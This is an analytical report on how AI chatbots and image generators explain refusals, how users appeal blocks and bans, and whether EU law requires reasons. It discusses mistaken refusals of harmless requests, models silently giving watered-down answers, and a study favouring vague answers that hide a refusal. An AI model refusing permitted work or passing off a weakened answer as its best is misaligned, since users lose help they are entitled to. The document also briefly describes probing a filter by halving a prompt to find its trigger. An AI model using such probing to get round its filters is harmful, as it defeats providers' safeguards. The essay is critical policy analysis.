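Anthropic sets a firmer minimum in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the values and behaviour the company trains Claude to have. By default, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, "even if it can't say why", so that they can look for help elsewhere. A business that builds on Claude can't switch this off. If an airline instructs its chatbot not to discuss the weather, Claude should obey but tell a customer who asks that it can't discuss the subject.

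The same standard covers partial refusals. Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, and it must not present a deliberately weaker answer as its best. It may withhold its reasons when that seems prudent. But Askell and Carlsmith list, among the habits of an overcautious model, helping with "a watered-down version of the task without telling the user why". The two passages are slightly inconsistent, since the first makes reasons optional and the second seems to expect them, but both rule out giving a weaker answer without telling the user.

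It seems right to put telling users that something was refused ahead of telling them why. Users can ask a pharmacist or try another chatbot without knowing why an answer is incomplete, but they have no reason to look further unless they know that it is.

These standards can improve only what the model itself writes. OpenAI says it may also block specific requests system-wide, but its document does not cover those measures. Similarly, training Claude cannot improve the error message of a separate filter. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the company intends.

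### The reasons models actually give

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, classified how models word their refusals. They sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and had GPT-5.5 sort the 3,200 responses. The models declined 77% of the time, and a filter blocked another 2% without any message from the model. GPT-5.5 agreed with human labellers about the reason for 72 of 77 refusals in a sample they had also labelled.

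| Main reason in the refusal | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| The request is harmful, improper or illegal | 70% |
| None | 23% |
| The provider's rules or the model's guidelines | 6% |
| The model is unable to do it | 1% |

GPT-4o, from 2024, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, gave a moral or legal reason in 92%. Most of the newer models give reasons for refusing, but they seldom name a rule that the user could look up and dispute.

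The prompts in this study were harmful by design, so a moral reason for refusing is often appropriate. When the refusal is a mistake, the same wording wrongly accuses the user. One prompt asked where to stab someone in order to paralyse them, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 added to its refusal that a user with "thoughts about harming others" should see a mental health professional. A crime novelist with a similar question might well receive the same advice. Even for prompts about suicide and self-harm, where clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude, about 40% of the refusals condemned the request.

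More than 90% of refusals by the OpenAI and Anthropic models of early 2024 included an apology, but by early 2026 no more than 4% did. An apology gives the user no information, though it avoids suggesting that the user is at fault. Li and colleagues studied only what models wrote, so their results don't show how many users feel judged.

Automated graders may influence how models explain refusals, because developers use them to train and compare models. Researchers disagree about what graders should reward. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes instructions for comparing two refusals of a dangerous request. The instructions favour a brief safety reason and penalise long refusals that repeat the risky content. For offensive requests, the instructions favour clarity, politeness and brevity but don't mention reasons.

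*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rates the severity of refusals from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. A refusal with minimal explanation scores 3, and one that explicitly cites a policy scores 4. The method applies this scale to harmless prompts, where every refusal is a mistake, so its main effect should be to discourage refusing. But when the model does refuse, it gets a lower severity score if it leaves out the rule, even though users with harmless requests most need to know it.

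### What users prefer

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to different kinds of refusal in *Let Them Down Easy!*. In the study, 480 people in the United States each judged eight answers to potentially sensitive questions. For each question, they imagined a harmless or a malicious motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people with.

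The answers came in five forms: a bare refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a refusal with related information, a vague answer that never mentioned refusing, and a full answer. Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales immediately after reading it.

Participants liked full answers best, vague answers second best, and bare refusals least. Explaining a refusal helped somewhat, especially with how open the model seemed about its decision. On every positive measure, the drop in ratings from a full answer to a vague one was less than half the drop to a bare refusal. Those measures included openness, so participants apparently found the vague answer more open than the bare refusal, even though it concealed that the model was refusing.

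Zheng and colleagues recommend vague partial answers to combine safety with a good experience. Their results support this only if the user's immediate impression is what matters. Each participant saw one answer to each question, with no full answer for comparison, and nothing depended on the missing details. A person who later discovered that a chatbot had left out the dose they needed might rate the same answer very differently. The study did not test a partial answer that states what it omits, the kind Anthropic's standard requires.

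User satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a refusal was correct. Participants who imagined a malicious motive reacted more negatively to a justified refusal than those who imagined a harmless motive did to a mistaken one. The participants were role-playing, and the researchers could not check how faithfully they did so. If real users react the same way, a provider that trained its model to please users would do more to placate malicious users than people who were refused by mistake.

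Comments on Sora, OpenAI's former video app, are less controlled evidence of how people react when their own requests are refused. Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, analysed 254 comments on 41 videos. One commenter reported "a violation for literally nothing", and another wrote that the app no longer allowed something it had allowed the day before. Others complained that videos disappeared without explanation and that users could not appeal.

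The researchers conclude that many users objected to the secrecy of moderation more than to moderation itself. Some comments support this. One user asked for "transparent moderation", and some scolded others for using celebrities' faces without consent. But another demanded an end to all content violations. The researchers don't report how many people held each view, and they collected only English comments on videos with at least ten comments, so the study doesn't show how common either attitude was.

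### The case for giving reasons

Giving a reason for a refusal helps the user correct a mistake. When Dai and colleagues ran their Wikipedia pages through OpenAI's moderation tool, 81.5% of the flags were for violence. One flagged passage described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. A biographer whose text triggered this flag could spot the error immediately if the refusal message mentioned violence. Otherwise, the biographer might suspect a ban on writing about politicians and cut the wrong sentences.

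Users also learn the rules from the reasons they are given. Written rules are often vague, so a refusal that names the rule and the offending part gives users an example of what the rule covers. They can then avoid the next refusal, and so can anyone they tell. The provider benefits too, because users can make more specific complaints when they know why something was refused.

The third argument, that people accept a decision more readily when they understand it, has weaker evidence behind it. In the experiment, explanations improved people's reactions only moderately, and less than a vague answer did. Acceptance also matters little if the explanation is false. A user may stop complaining only because the chatbot misled them into believing that a page was too long to repeat. The better argument for giving true reasons is that they let users find out when the system is wrong.

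### The case against

Explaining a refusal can help people evade the rules, much as publishing a blocklist would. This is a serious objection when the request concerns weapons or computer attacks, where one successful evasion may do great harm.

For most requests, though, hiding what triggered a refusal does less to prevent evasion than it seems to. If one phrase in a 16-phrase prompt triggers the filter, a methodical evader can find it in four attempts by testing half the phrases, seeing whether the filter blocks them, and repeatedly halving the group that must contain the trigger. An honest user who doesn't think of this method may need many more attempts, like the painter who lost his account after about ten versions of his skull.

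A provider can limit the number of blocked attempts to make it harder to find what triggers a filter by trial and error, but this also stops honest users from doing so. An artist with years of work in one account has more to lose than an evader who can open another. Filters that evaluate the whole request are harder to probe by trial and error, but telling users which part of the request was at fault also reveals less about the filter.

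Some evidence from Sora suggests that withholding reasons doesn't prevent evasion. Shen and colleagues found users sharing ways around its filters in the same comments in which others complained that nobody explained the rules. The study shows that users can work out and share what triggers a filter without the provider's help, but not whether explanations would have led to more evasion or less.

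The other objection is that giving a reason can amount to accusing an innocent person, which a bare refusal avoids. A woman who wants a diagram of a breast examination may be insulted to learn that her request was "sexual". A message about sexual content involving minors would be far worse, because it suggests a serious crime.

Better wording removes most of this problem. "Our filter flagged this picture as possible nudity" describes the software's finding and makes clear that it may be wrong, whereas "I can't help you create sexual content" describes what the user was trying to do. For the most serious categories, a provider could say that an automated check stopped the request and that this is not a finding about the user.

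### Reasons that carry little risk

The two objections apply to some kinds of information much more than to others.

| Information | Use to an honest user | Use to an evader |
|---|---|---|
| The system refused; it did not break down | Stops pointless retries | Almost none |
| The filter flagged the prompt, or the picture | Shows what to change | Small |
| The broad category and the published rule | Reveals mistakes and teaches the rule | Small, since most evaders know what they are asking for |
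| Whether the refusal counts against the account | Prevents an accidental suspension | Some, if it reveals the limit |
| The exact word or phrase | Often solves the problem | Depends on the category |
| The classifier's score and threshold | Little | Large, since it measures progress after each change |

Providers could give the first three in nearly every case. The image error that listed a stage and a category shows that OpenAI's software already produces this information for developers, so showing it to ordinary users should take little extra work. A provider could also tell users when a refusal comes from a developer's restriction or from the teenage version of ChatGPT. A novelist mistaken for a sixteen-year-old would then know to check her age setting before rewriting her love scene.

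The hardest decision is whether to tell users the exact phrase that triggered a refusal, and it should depend on the harm that could result. If a provider names "blood" as the trigger in a request for a gory painting, the worst likely outcome is a picture slightly more graphic than the rules allow. For biological weapons, even a small hint about what the filter misses could be too risky, so the provider should say only that it refused the request and under which category. The case for naming the phrase is especially strong when it is the name of a group, as with the wedding picture. If the woman knew that "Muslim" was the trigger, she could leave it out and still describe the clothes and the ceremony, and she would have evidence of unequal treatment if she wanted to complain.

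## What users can appeal, and how appeals turn out

If the woman who asked for a picture of her Muslim wedding changes "Muslim" to "Christian" and the filter allows the request, she has evidence of a mistake. That evidence helps her only if someone at the company will look at it and can change the decision.

An appeal is a request that the provider review and reverse a particular decision. Most other things a refused user can do, such as sending feedback, leave the decision as it was. In *Content not permitted with "make a story about a prince..."*, a post on Google's developer forum, Smiljkovic complained that he could generate little more than turtles going through mud. Someone replied asking which model and prompt he was using. His answer might help Google improve a later filter, but nobody offered to review the refusals he had received.

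Other users reword the prompt. niji・journey's *My prompt is constantly getting rejected, what am I doing wrong?* tells users of Midjourney's sister service that a rejection is not a ban and only means they need to "refine" the prompt. But rewording doesn't reverse the original block or remove any mark it left on the account. A user who switches to another service may get the original picture there, but the first service's filter keeps making the same mistake with other people.

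### Grounds for an appeal

Users need grounds for an appeal as well as somewhere to send it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They count reviewing the decision, correcting it or running the procedure again as forms of revoking. Their main examples are automated decisions about jobs and loans, but the definition applies equally well to filters.

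They distinguish contestability from recourse, which they define narrowly as guidance on how to get a better decision next time. A counterfactual explanation, which describes how a different input would have changed the result, can serve either purpose. If Midjourney told the history teacher that the army surgeon prompt would have been accepted without the blood, the teacher would know how to change the next prompt but would have no ground for an appeal, because Midjourney's rules ban blood. The woman's discovery about "Christian" is a ground for an appeal, because her religion should have made no difference.

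Huang and Grote also distinguish two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, and the overturn standard if it justifies reversing the decision. They require only the first for contestability, which seems right, since a user can't be expected to prove what happened inside a filter.

Getting a different result after swapping one word may not meet even the lower standard, because refusals are partly random. Suppose the woman tries each version five times, and the filter blocks every request for a Muslim wedding and none for a Christian one. If the word made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 252 chance that five blocks in ten attempts would all fall on the Muslim wedding. That should be enough to trigger a review. But the painter of the skull lost his account after about ten attempts. Huang and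 Grote propose letting people test their own variations on a model a limited number of times. Users of image generators can already do this by retyping the prompt, so the provider would only have to promise not to count a few such tests as violations.

A user may have the evidence for an appeal or a way to file one, but not both. The woman has good evidence but may have nowhere to send it. If a company closes someone's account with a notice that gives no reason, that person may have an appeal form but not know what to contest.

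### Refusals are missing from OpenAI's list

According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), users can appeal if the company takes enforcement action over their content or activity. Examples include restricting or closing an account, sending a warning, stopping someone from sharing content, blocking a search result, limiting who can see a customised version of ChatGPT, and removing a forum post. Refusing a prompt is not among the examples. OpenAI could treat a refusal as enforcement too, since the list is not exhaustive, but nothing on the page suggests that it does.

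In its help article on blocked prompts, OpenAI invites users who suspect a mistake to contact support, which it says can "help clarify any issues". It doesn't promise to review the block, reply by a certain date or run the prompt if the user is right.

In the forum thread *Moderation cannot be appealed, is this an OpenAI trick?*, a developer describes trying to appeal a block through OpenAI's help centre. The prompt was for a fine-art photograph of a woman on a white studio floor, wrapped in transparent plastic film that "reveals her form". OpenAI's system blocked it as sexual. The error message included a request number to quote to the help centre if the block seemed wrong. The help centre's chatbot first said that an appeal was possible, then that nobody could appeal through the developer interface, and finally that users on free and some cheaper plans might have no way to contact support.

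The chatbot's answers are weak evidence of OpenAI's policy, and the block was not clearly a mistake. Another user said that transparent plastic was likely to cause trouble. But the developer had followed the instructions in the error message and still had not found a person to ask. Other forum members explained that you can reach one by telling the chatbot you want a human or by writing to a general support address.

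### Other providers

Anthropic, Google, Midjourney and xAI don't offer much more. Anthropic explains how to contest bans and warnings but doesn't say how to contest an individual refusal by Claude. xAI's rules now appear under the name SpaceXSI. In its *Acceptable Use Policy*, SpaceXSI (2026) threatens violators with suspension or termination, tells users how to report bad content from Grok, and gives a support address, but doesn't mention appeals.

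The evidence about Google comes from users' posts. They describe informal help with refusals, such as Smiljkovic received, and a form for appealing account suspensions on Antigravity, Google's AI-assisted programming tool. Other Google products may have a review process that these posts don't mention. Gao and colleagues found the same imbalance between accounts and refusals in 2024, when only 5 of 14 tools described a way to appeal, mostly for accounts.

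After fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest spread in March 2023, Midjourney blocked the word "arrest" and many others, which also stopped innocent pictures. It then replaced the word list with a two-step check, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*. A quick scan looked for violations. If it flagged a prompt, the user could object, and a more powerful AI system reviewed it. Because this review was expensive, Midjourney allowed 25 objections a day, but successful ones didn't count toward the limit. The company hoped to give people "an almost 100% chance of getting innocent prompts through".

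Midjourney let users appeal a single refusal to a second AI, without human labour. In April, Boucher (2023) made many pictures from a prompt for news footage of Trump jumping off a table in a courtroom. In July, Midjourney blocked the same prompt, and the second AI rejected his appeal. When he then tried the button to notify the developers, he got a message that his prompt had expired. The AI may have been right, since realistic "news footage" of a politician in a violent scene could easily mislead people. The broken button is harder to excuse, because it was the only step that might have reached a person.

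Midjourney's current guidelines describe automatic blocks, warnings, time-outs and bans, but no way to appeal them. The company tells users that it takes feedback on moderation very seriously, but that its decision making "is not a democracy".

### Filing an appeal

The procedures for accounts are more definite. OpenAI asks people whose account has been deactivated to appeal through the link in the email that announced it. If they can't open the email, they can fill in a form, and if they never received the email, they can use the help centre's chat. OpenAI asks for their user and organisation numbers, any relevant context, the dates on which somebody else may have used the account, and details of any charges they don't recognise. These questions suit the victim of a hacker much better than a painter defending a picture of a skull, who can only make his case under "relevant context".

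OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes the same route for warnings, so users can object before any ban cuts off their access. OpenAI says in its EU transparency report for 2024 that a human reviews appeals against closed accounts.

OpenAI says it will respond to appeals "as promptly as possible" but gives no deadline. It *may* notify users of its decision with details and reasons, and it *may* reassess the case in light of what they send. Its only firm commitment is to reverse the action if the appeal succeeds.

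At Anthropic, banned users have to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, and the company's Safeguards team can then investigate. Users who think a warning was a mistake can email the company instead, and members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can click a button to request a review. Anthropic doesn't set a deadline for replies or promise to give reasons for its decisions, and it warns that replies are taking longer than normal. Banned users can delete their accounts and export their data even if an appeal fails, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

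Neither company promises that someone uninvolved in the original decision will review the appeal. An appeal is much less likely to uncover a mistake if it goes to the same reviewer, or to a colleague who sees the same information.

A stated deadline tells users when to complain, though it doesn't guarantee a quick answer. The forum post *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026) is from a user who expected to get his Antigravity account back within 24 to 72 hours of appealing but was still waiting after 90 hours. An OpenAI user in the same position would have no stated deadline to cite. Complaints can also go unanswered. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, covers reports of harmful ChatGPT answers submitted through OpenAI's EU reporting form. Because these were reports of bad content rather than appeals, they are weak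 evidence of how OpenAI treats banned users.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic is unusual in publishing how many appeals it receives and how many succeed. The percentages below follow from its rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Bans appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
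| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Anthropic (2026) reports that bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the rise in reversals. The company may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or it may have banned different kinds of accounts. The counts are consistent with all three explanations.

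We can't conclude that 10.6% of all the bans, or about 1.2 million, were wrong, because the people who appealed may not be typical of everyone banned. A person who did nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than a spammer, who can open another account. But some innocent people never see the notice or don't think an appeal is worth the trouble.

The size of the problem becomes clearer with a little algebra. Let *w* be the share of bans that are wrongful, *a* the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *s* the share of their appeals that succeed. If Anthropic never reverses a correct ban, then

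*w* = (reversals ÷ bans) ÷ (*a* × *s*)

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, equal to 0.37% of its bans in that period. These counts are consistent with a wrongful ban rate of 0.37% if every wrongly banned user appealed and won, or 7.4% (840,000 bans) if only one in ten appealed and half of those won.

Anthropic's ban total is not a measure of misuse, because some of the people banned had merely signed up from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Such a ban can be correct even if every prompt was harmless. In the text accompanying the 2024 figures, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its usage policy, as did Anthropic (2025) for the first half of 2025. From the next edition on, Anthropic (2026) also mentioned its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. This may be a change in the wording or in the counting.

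Timing could also distort the success rate. If Anthropic receives an appeal in June and reverses the ban in July, the appeal and the reversal fall in different rows of the table. When appeals are rising fast, this makes the success rate look lower than it is. A reversal also does not necessarily mean that the ban was a mistake when Anthropic imposed it. For example, someone may have used a stolen account to send thousands of forbidden prompts before its owner got it back.

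Social networks and other large platforms reverse a far larger share of contested decisions than Anthropic does. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users had appealed internally. Maynard calculated a reversal rate of 39.1% for the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome in the platforms' own data for the second half of 2025. A few companies, including TikTok and Facebook, accounted for most of the complaints. Anthropic's lower rate could mean that it bans users more carefully or that it is less willing to reverse its bans. The decisions also differ, since platforms often remove a single post on slight evidence, while a ban usually follows repeated violations.

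These numbers on bans don't include refused prompts, so they don't show how often Claude or its filters wrongly refuse requests.

### What OpenAI publishes instead

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives no totals for bans, appeals or reversals, but it links to reports that OpenAI files under the EU's Digital Services Act. It does count government requests for user data. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 requests for data other than content, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. It also sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation.

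Those reports cover only users in the EU. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, users can challenge "certain moderation decisions", and the numbers of complaints are in separate spreadsheets. The spreadsheets are easy to misread without the letter. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service, so a count of "suspensions" will include people who never lost access. OpenAI also counts both measures when it takes two over one piece of content.

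A more basic reason refusals are hard to find in this kind of reporting is that companies may see them as part of how the product works. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), which covers only some features of the Claude website, describes the training that teaches Claude to decline harmful requests as "safety-by-design", in addition to the content moderation that the report counts. A company that sees refusals this way will tend not to count them as decisions about its users, and so will have no reason to offer an appeal.

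### Do providers owe refused users a review?

The argument that they do has four premises about refusals and one about duty:

1. A refusal affects the user.
2. It may be wrong.
3. The user often knows facts that the system lacks.
4. The provider can review the refusal at a reasonable cost.
5. Whoever makes such a decision owes the person affected a review.
6. So providers owe refused users a review.

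The measurements of false refusals leave no doubt about the second premise. The others need more work.

The first premise is true but too weak to support a duty. Midjourney warns that its filters may block "seemingly innocent prompts" and adds that blocked jobs cost no credits, so many refused users lose very little. Nobody thinks a print shop owes a hearing to every customer whose T-shirt it declines to print. The argument therefore has to be about refusals with more serious effects, such as a blocked diagram of a breast examination or any refusal that counts towards a ban. It should also include refusals based on a user's religion, even if the picture was trivial, because the unequal treatment is wrong in itself.

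A user whose prompt is refused can try a rival service, but this doesn't always help much. OpenAI offers its moderation classifier to other developers, so another app may block the same prompt. Having alternatives also doesn't excuse discrimination, such as a shop turning people away because of their religion.

The third premise holds for only some facts. The woman can explain that the diagram is for a health leaflet, and a reviewer can confirm from the picture that it is suitable for one. In such cases, a user's explanation helps even if the reviewer doesn't trust the user. But the appeal of the nurse who asks about a dangerous dose depends on whether she is a nurse, and anyone can claim to be one. Her explanation helps only if the provider has a way to check it, as OpenAI does when it lets adults prove their age.

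The most obvious objection to the fourth premise is the volume of appeals. If OpenAI blocked one request for every hundred of the 4 billion images it generates each week, it would block 40 million requests a week. If users appealed 3.5% of those blocks, the rate at which they appeal Anthropic's bans, there would be 1.4 million appeals a week. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take about 1,200 people working full time.

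Human review of every contested refusal would be expensive, but a rich company could do it. The 165 million appeals in the Commission's count arrived over roughly two years, or about 1.6 million a week, although many companies shared the work and software may have done part of it. Privacy is a bigger problem than expense, because 1,200 strangers would be reading prompts that people thought were private, and this makes such review hard to recommend. Volume is a much weaker objection to human review of bans, which are far fewer than refusals and do far more harm to innocent users. Anthropic's 398,000 appeals in six months would occupy about 13 people at two minutes each, or about 130 at twenty minutes.

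People could also abuse appeals by flooding the reviewers or by testing which wording gets a forbidden request through. OpenAI warns that misuse of its complaints process, such as "manifestly unfounded notices", may lead to action. It needs some power like this to stop automated floods. But a user who can't see the rule can't always tell whether a complaint is unfounded, and fear of a penalty would discourage timid people more than determined ones. Limiting the number of appeals also prevents floods, without threatening users with a penalty.

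*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) supports the claim about duty with an argument about legitimacy, which Abiri uses to mean a belief among the people subject to a power that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. An accurate system can still lack legitimacy. Social networks, for example, made it easier to publish but were then attacked for deciding who could be heard. One of Abiri's remedies is a principle of contestation, which guarantees people a "credible second look" through accessible challenges, impartial review and effective redress. The reviews should have published timelines, and they should correct the rules as well as individual outcomes.

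This is plausible as a prediction of what people will accept, but it is less useful for deciding what they are owed, since people can accept an unfair procedure or resent a fair one. Abiri also points out that good internal procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot give it public authority to make them. The original argument therefore supports only a narrower conclusion, that providers owe a proper review by a person to users they penalise and to users seriously harmed by a refusal. They owe everyone else some reasonable way of catching mistakes, which can be inexpensive.

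### Cheaper forms of review

Midjourney's second automated check is the obvious model. It would be better if users could add a sentence of context that the first filter didn't have, such as "this is for a leaflet on breast cancer". The second check also has to differ from the first, because a system that has learned the same associations will repeat the same mistakes.

In the earlier invented example of a filter with two thresholds, the lower threshold blocks 9,500 violations and 19,800 harmless requests. Suppose everyone who is blocked asks for a recheck, which clears 90% of the harmless requests but also 10% of the violations. That frees 17,820 harmless requests and lets 950 violations through. Raising the threshold freed the same number of harmless requests but let through 1,500 more violations than the lower threshold did. The recheck does better because it uses a more accurate system,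 which is practical because it runs on only 3% of prompts.

The result depends on who asks for a recheck. If 60% of the violators ask but only 20% of the honest users do, rechecks free 3,564 harmless requests and 570 violations. That is about six harmless requests for each violation, compared with twelve when the threshold was raised. The recheck button should be next to the refusal, because one hidden in a help centre will attract mainly persistent people, many of whom have bad reasons for persisting.

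A daily limit on rechecks is better at controlling their cost than at preventing evasion. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, 25 independent attempts would succeed at least once 93% of the time. For requests about biological weapons, a provider would be right to allow very few rechecks or none.

Companies can estimate how often their systems make mistakes by having people review a random sample of decisions. OpenAI said in its report for 2024 that human raters periodically check the output of its automated systems. Suppose they reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen blocks and found that 200 were mistaken. The true share would probably be within about two and a half percentage points of 20%, and at two minutes per block the review would take 33 hours. The same method could be used to estimate Anthropic's rate of wrongful bans, which can't be calculated from its appeal figures. Either company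 could publish its error rate without revealing anything about how its filters work.

In Huang and Grote's terms, a sample helps with justification, the question of whether a company should be using the system at all, on which the company bears the burden of proof. Sampling can supplement individual complaints but cannot replace them, because it doesn't help people whose prompts were not in the sample and it can miss rare mistakes. If one block in 10,000 involves a Muslim wedding, a sample of 1,000 will most likely contain none, but each couple affected would know that something was wrong.

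A third option is to involve a person only after repeated refusals. According to the 2024 report, OpenAI's software tracks each account's violations and sends warnings automatically, while the violations that could close an account "typically" result from human review. A provider could also offer a review after, for example, the third block on similar prompts, and stop counting violations until the review is done. A reviewer who saw ten versions of a skull against a radiant sun would quickly understand that the user was a painter trying to find the word that triggered the refusals.

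Relatively few people would reach the third block, so reviewers' workload would be modest. Some of those people would be trying to evade the filter, but a reviewer who sees a whole series of attempts can recognise evasion more easily than a filter that sees one prompt at a time. The design's weakness is that it helps only people who persist. The woman who wants the breast diagram may well give up after the first refusal, and only a recheck she could request immediately would help her.

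## What the law gives a refused user

Midjourney once let users contest a blocked prompt, but its current guidelines no longer mention a way to do so. A company can withdraw an appeal process unless the law requires it. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, comes closest to requiring one. Lawmakers wrote it with social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind, so a refused user first has to show that a chatbot is a kind of service the Act covers.

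### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The Act covers only "intermediary services", which transmit or store information for other people. The final text from the Council of the EU defines a hosting service as one that stores information users provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes this information public when the user asks, as Facebook does with posts. A search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites.

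| Article | What the provider must do | Which services it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Give users a contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools | All intermediary services |
| 14 | State its restrictions in clear, unambiguous terms and apply them diligently, objectively and proportionately | All intermediary services |
| 17 | Give specific reasons for removing or hiding a user's content, or for suspending the service or account | Hosting services, including platforms |
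| 20 | Accept free complaints against such decisions for at least six months | Online platforms, except most small ones |
| 21 | Cooperate with an independent settlement body that the user chooses | Online platforms, except most small ones |

Midjourney's list of gore, which ends in "etc.", would be hard to defend as unambiguous under Article 14. Providers must also describe their moderation tools, including automated ones. The article doesn't mention word lists or thresholds, so OpenAI can probably keep its blocklist secret as long as it discloses that it uses one.

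Article 17 requires much of what refusal messages leave out. The provider has to give the facts it relied on, disclose any use of automated tools, name the clause the user broke, explain why the content breaks it, and tell the user how to contest the decision. Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform must reverse a mistaken decision without undue delay. A settlement body under Article 21 normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. The user pays little or nothing, even after losing, unless they acted in bad faith. The platform doesn't have to accept the outcome, but the user can go to court at any stage.

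Article 12 might have helped the developer whom OpenAI's help-centre chatbot sent in circles. OpenAI's page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists that same chatbot as the contact point for users in the EU, along with an American toll-free number. If neither leads to a person, OpenAI seems to be breaking Article 12.

### Is a refusal a restriction on what the user provided?

The duty to give reasons concerns information that users provide. To apply it to a blocked prompt, someone would have to argue roughly as follows:

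1. The user provides the prompt.
2. The chatbot stores the prompt at the user's request, so it is a hosting service.
3. A refusal is one of the restrictions listed in Article 17.
4. The provider refuses because the prompt conflicts with its terms.
5. So the provider owes the user a statement of reasons.

In *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the lawyers Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo argue that chatbots fit the Act's categories badly, partly because the user provides only the prompt and the system generates the answer.

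The claim about storage is more contested. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) defends it by arguing that using ChatGPT amounts to an implicit request for storage, since people return to old conversations, continue them and share them, which they could not do unless ChatGPT kept the prompts. This is plausible for a saved conversation, but much less so for a single request through a developer interface, where the user may not want the prompt kept.

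On the other side, Lorente and Gardhouse report Hacker and colleagues' view that these systems are not hosts, because the model, not the user, produces the text. Hacker and colleagues also rely on a 2011 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can lose host status by giving up its neutral position, for instance by promoting what users post. A system that writes the content itself interferes far more. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for a chatbot's output and base their case on prompts and on custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that users can build. That seems the better view, since storing what a user writes and generating a reply are separate activities, even when the same company does both.

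But even if OpenAI hosts the prompt, a refusal hardly restricts it. When ChatGPT refuses to paint the army surgeon, the teacher's prompt normally stays in the conversation, where the teacher can still read it. The teacher doesn't get the picture, but the teacher didn't provide the picture, and if a filter stopped the prompt, the picture never existed.

Article 17 also covers suspending the service "in whole or in part", but this fits a user who loses access to image generation for a day much better than one whose prompt is refused. A lawyer could argue that refusing a prompt withholds part of the service, but that would make every unanswered request a suspension, which stretches the word well beyond its ordinary meaning.

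Another problem is that Article 17 applies only when the provider acts because the information is illegal or conflicts with its terms. If a model refuses a harmless request merely because it resembles the harmful ones in its training, the company can say that it never found any conflict and that Article 17 therefore doesn't apply. On this reading, users whose harmless requests were refused would have less legal protection than users who had actually broken the rules.

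Uploads and shared conversations fit the Act better than prompts. OpenAI says in its report for 2024 that when its classifiers flag an uploaded picture as possible child abuse material, it removes the picture until a person has reviewed it. If a mother uploads a family photograph from the beach and OpenAI removes it, the removal comes much closer to what Article 17 describes, because she provided the picture herself. OpenAI may also disable a link through which a user has shared a conversation. Suppose ChatGPT makes the picture of the surgeon, the teacher shares the conversation with a class, and OpenAI disables the link. The teacher then has a good claim to be given reasons, but would have had almost none if ChatGPT had refused to make the picture. A company therefore has fewer duties under the Act if it blocks a picture early than if it allows the picture and hides it later.

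The rules on complaints and out-of-court settlement bind only services that also make users' information public. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that ChatGPT does not do this with prompts. Anyone with the link can open a shared conversation, but no public directory lists it. Public custom GPTs do qualify, because any registered user can find them. A user could therefore complain under Article 20 if their GPT disappears from OpenAI's store, but not if a GPT refuses their prompt.

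### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Act places extra duties on search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. OpenAI estimates ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 30, 2026.

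A Commission source had said in advance that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can direct people to a website, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. The source added that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the formal statement, which describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine".

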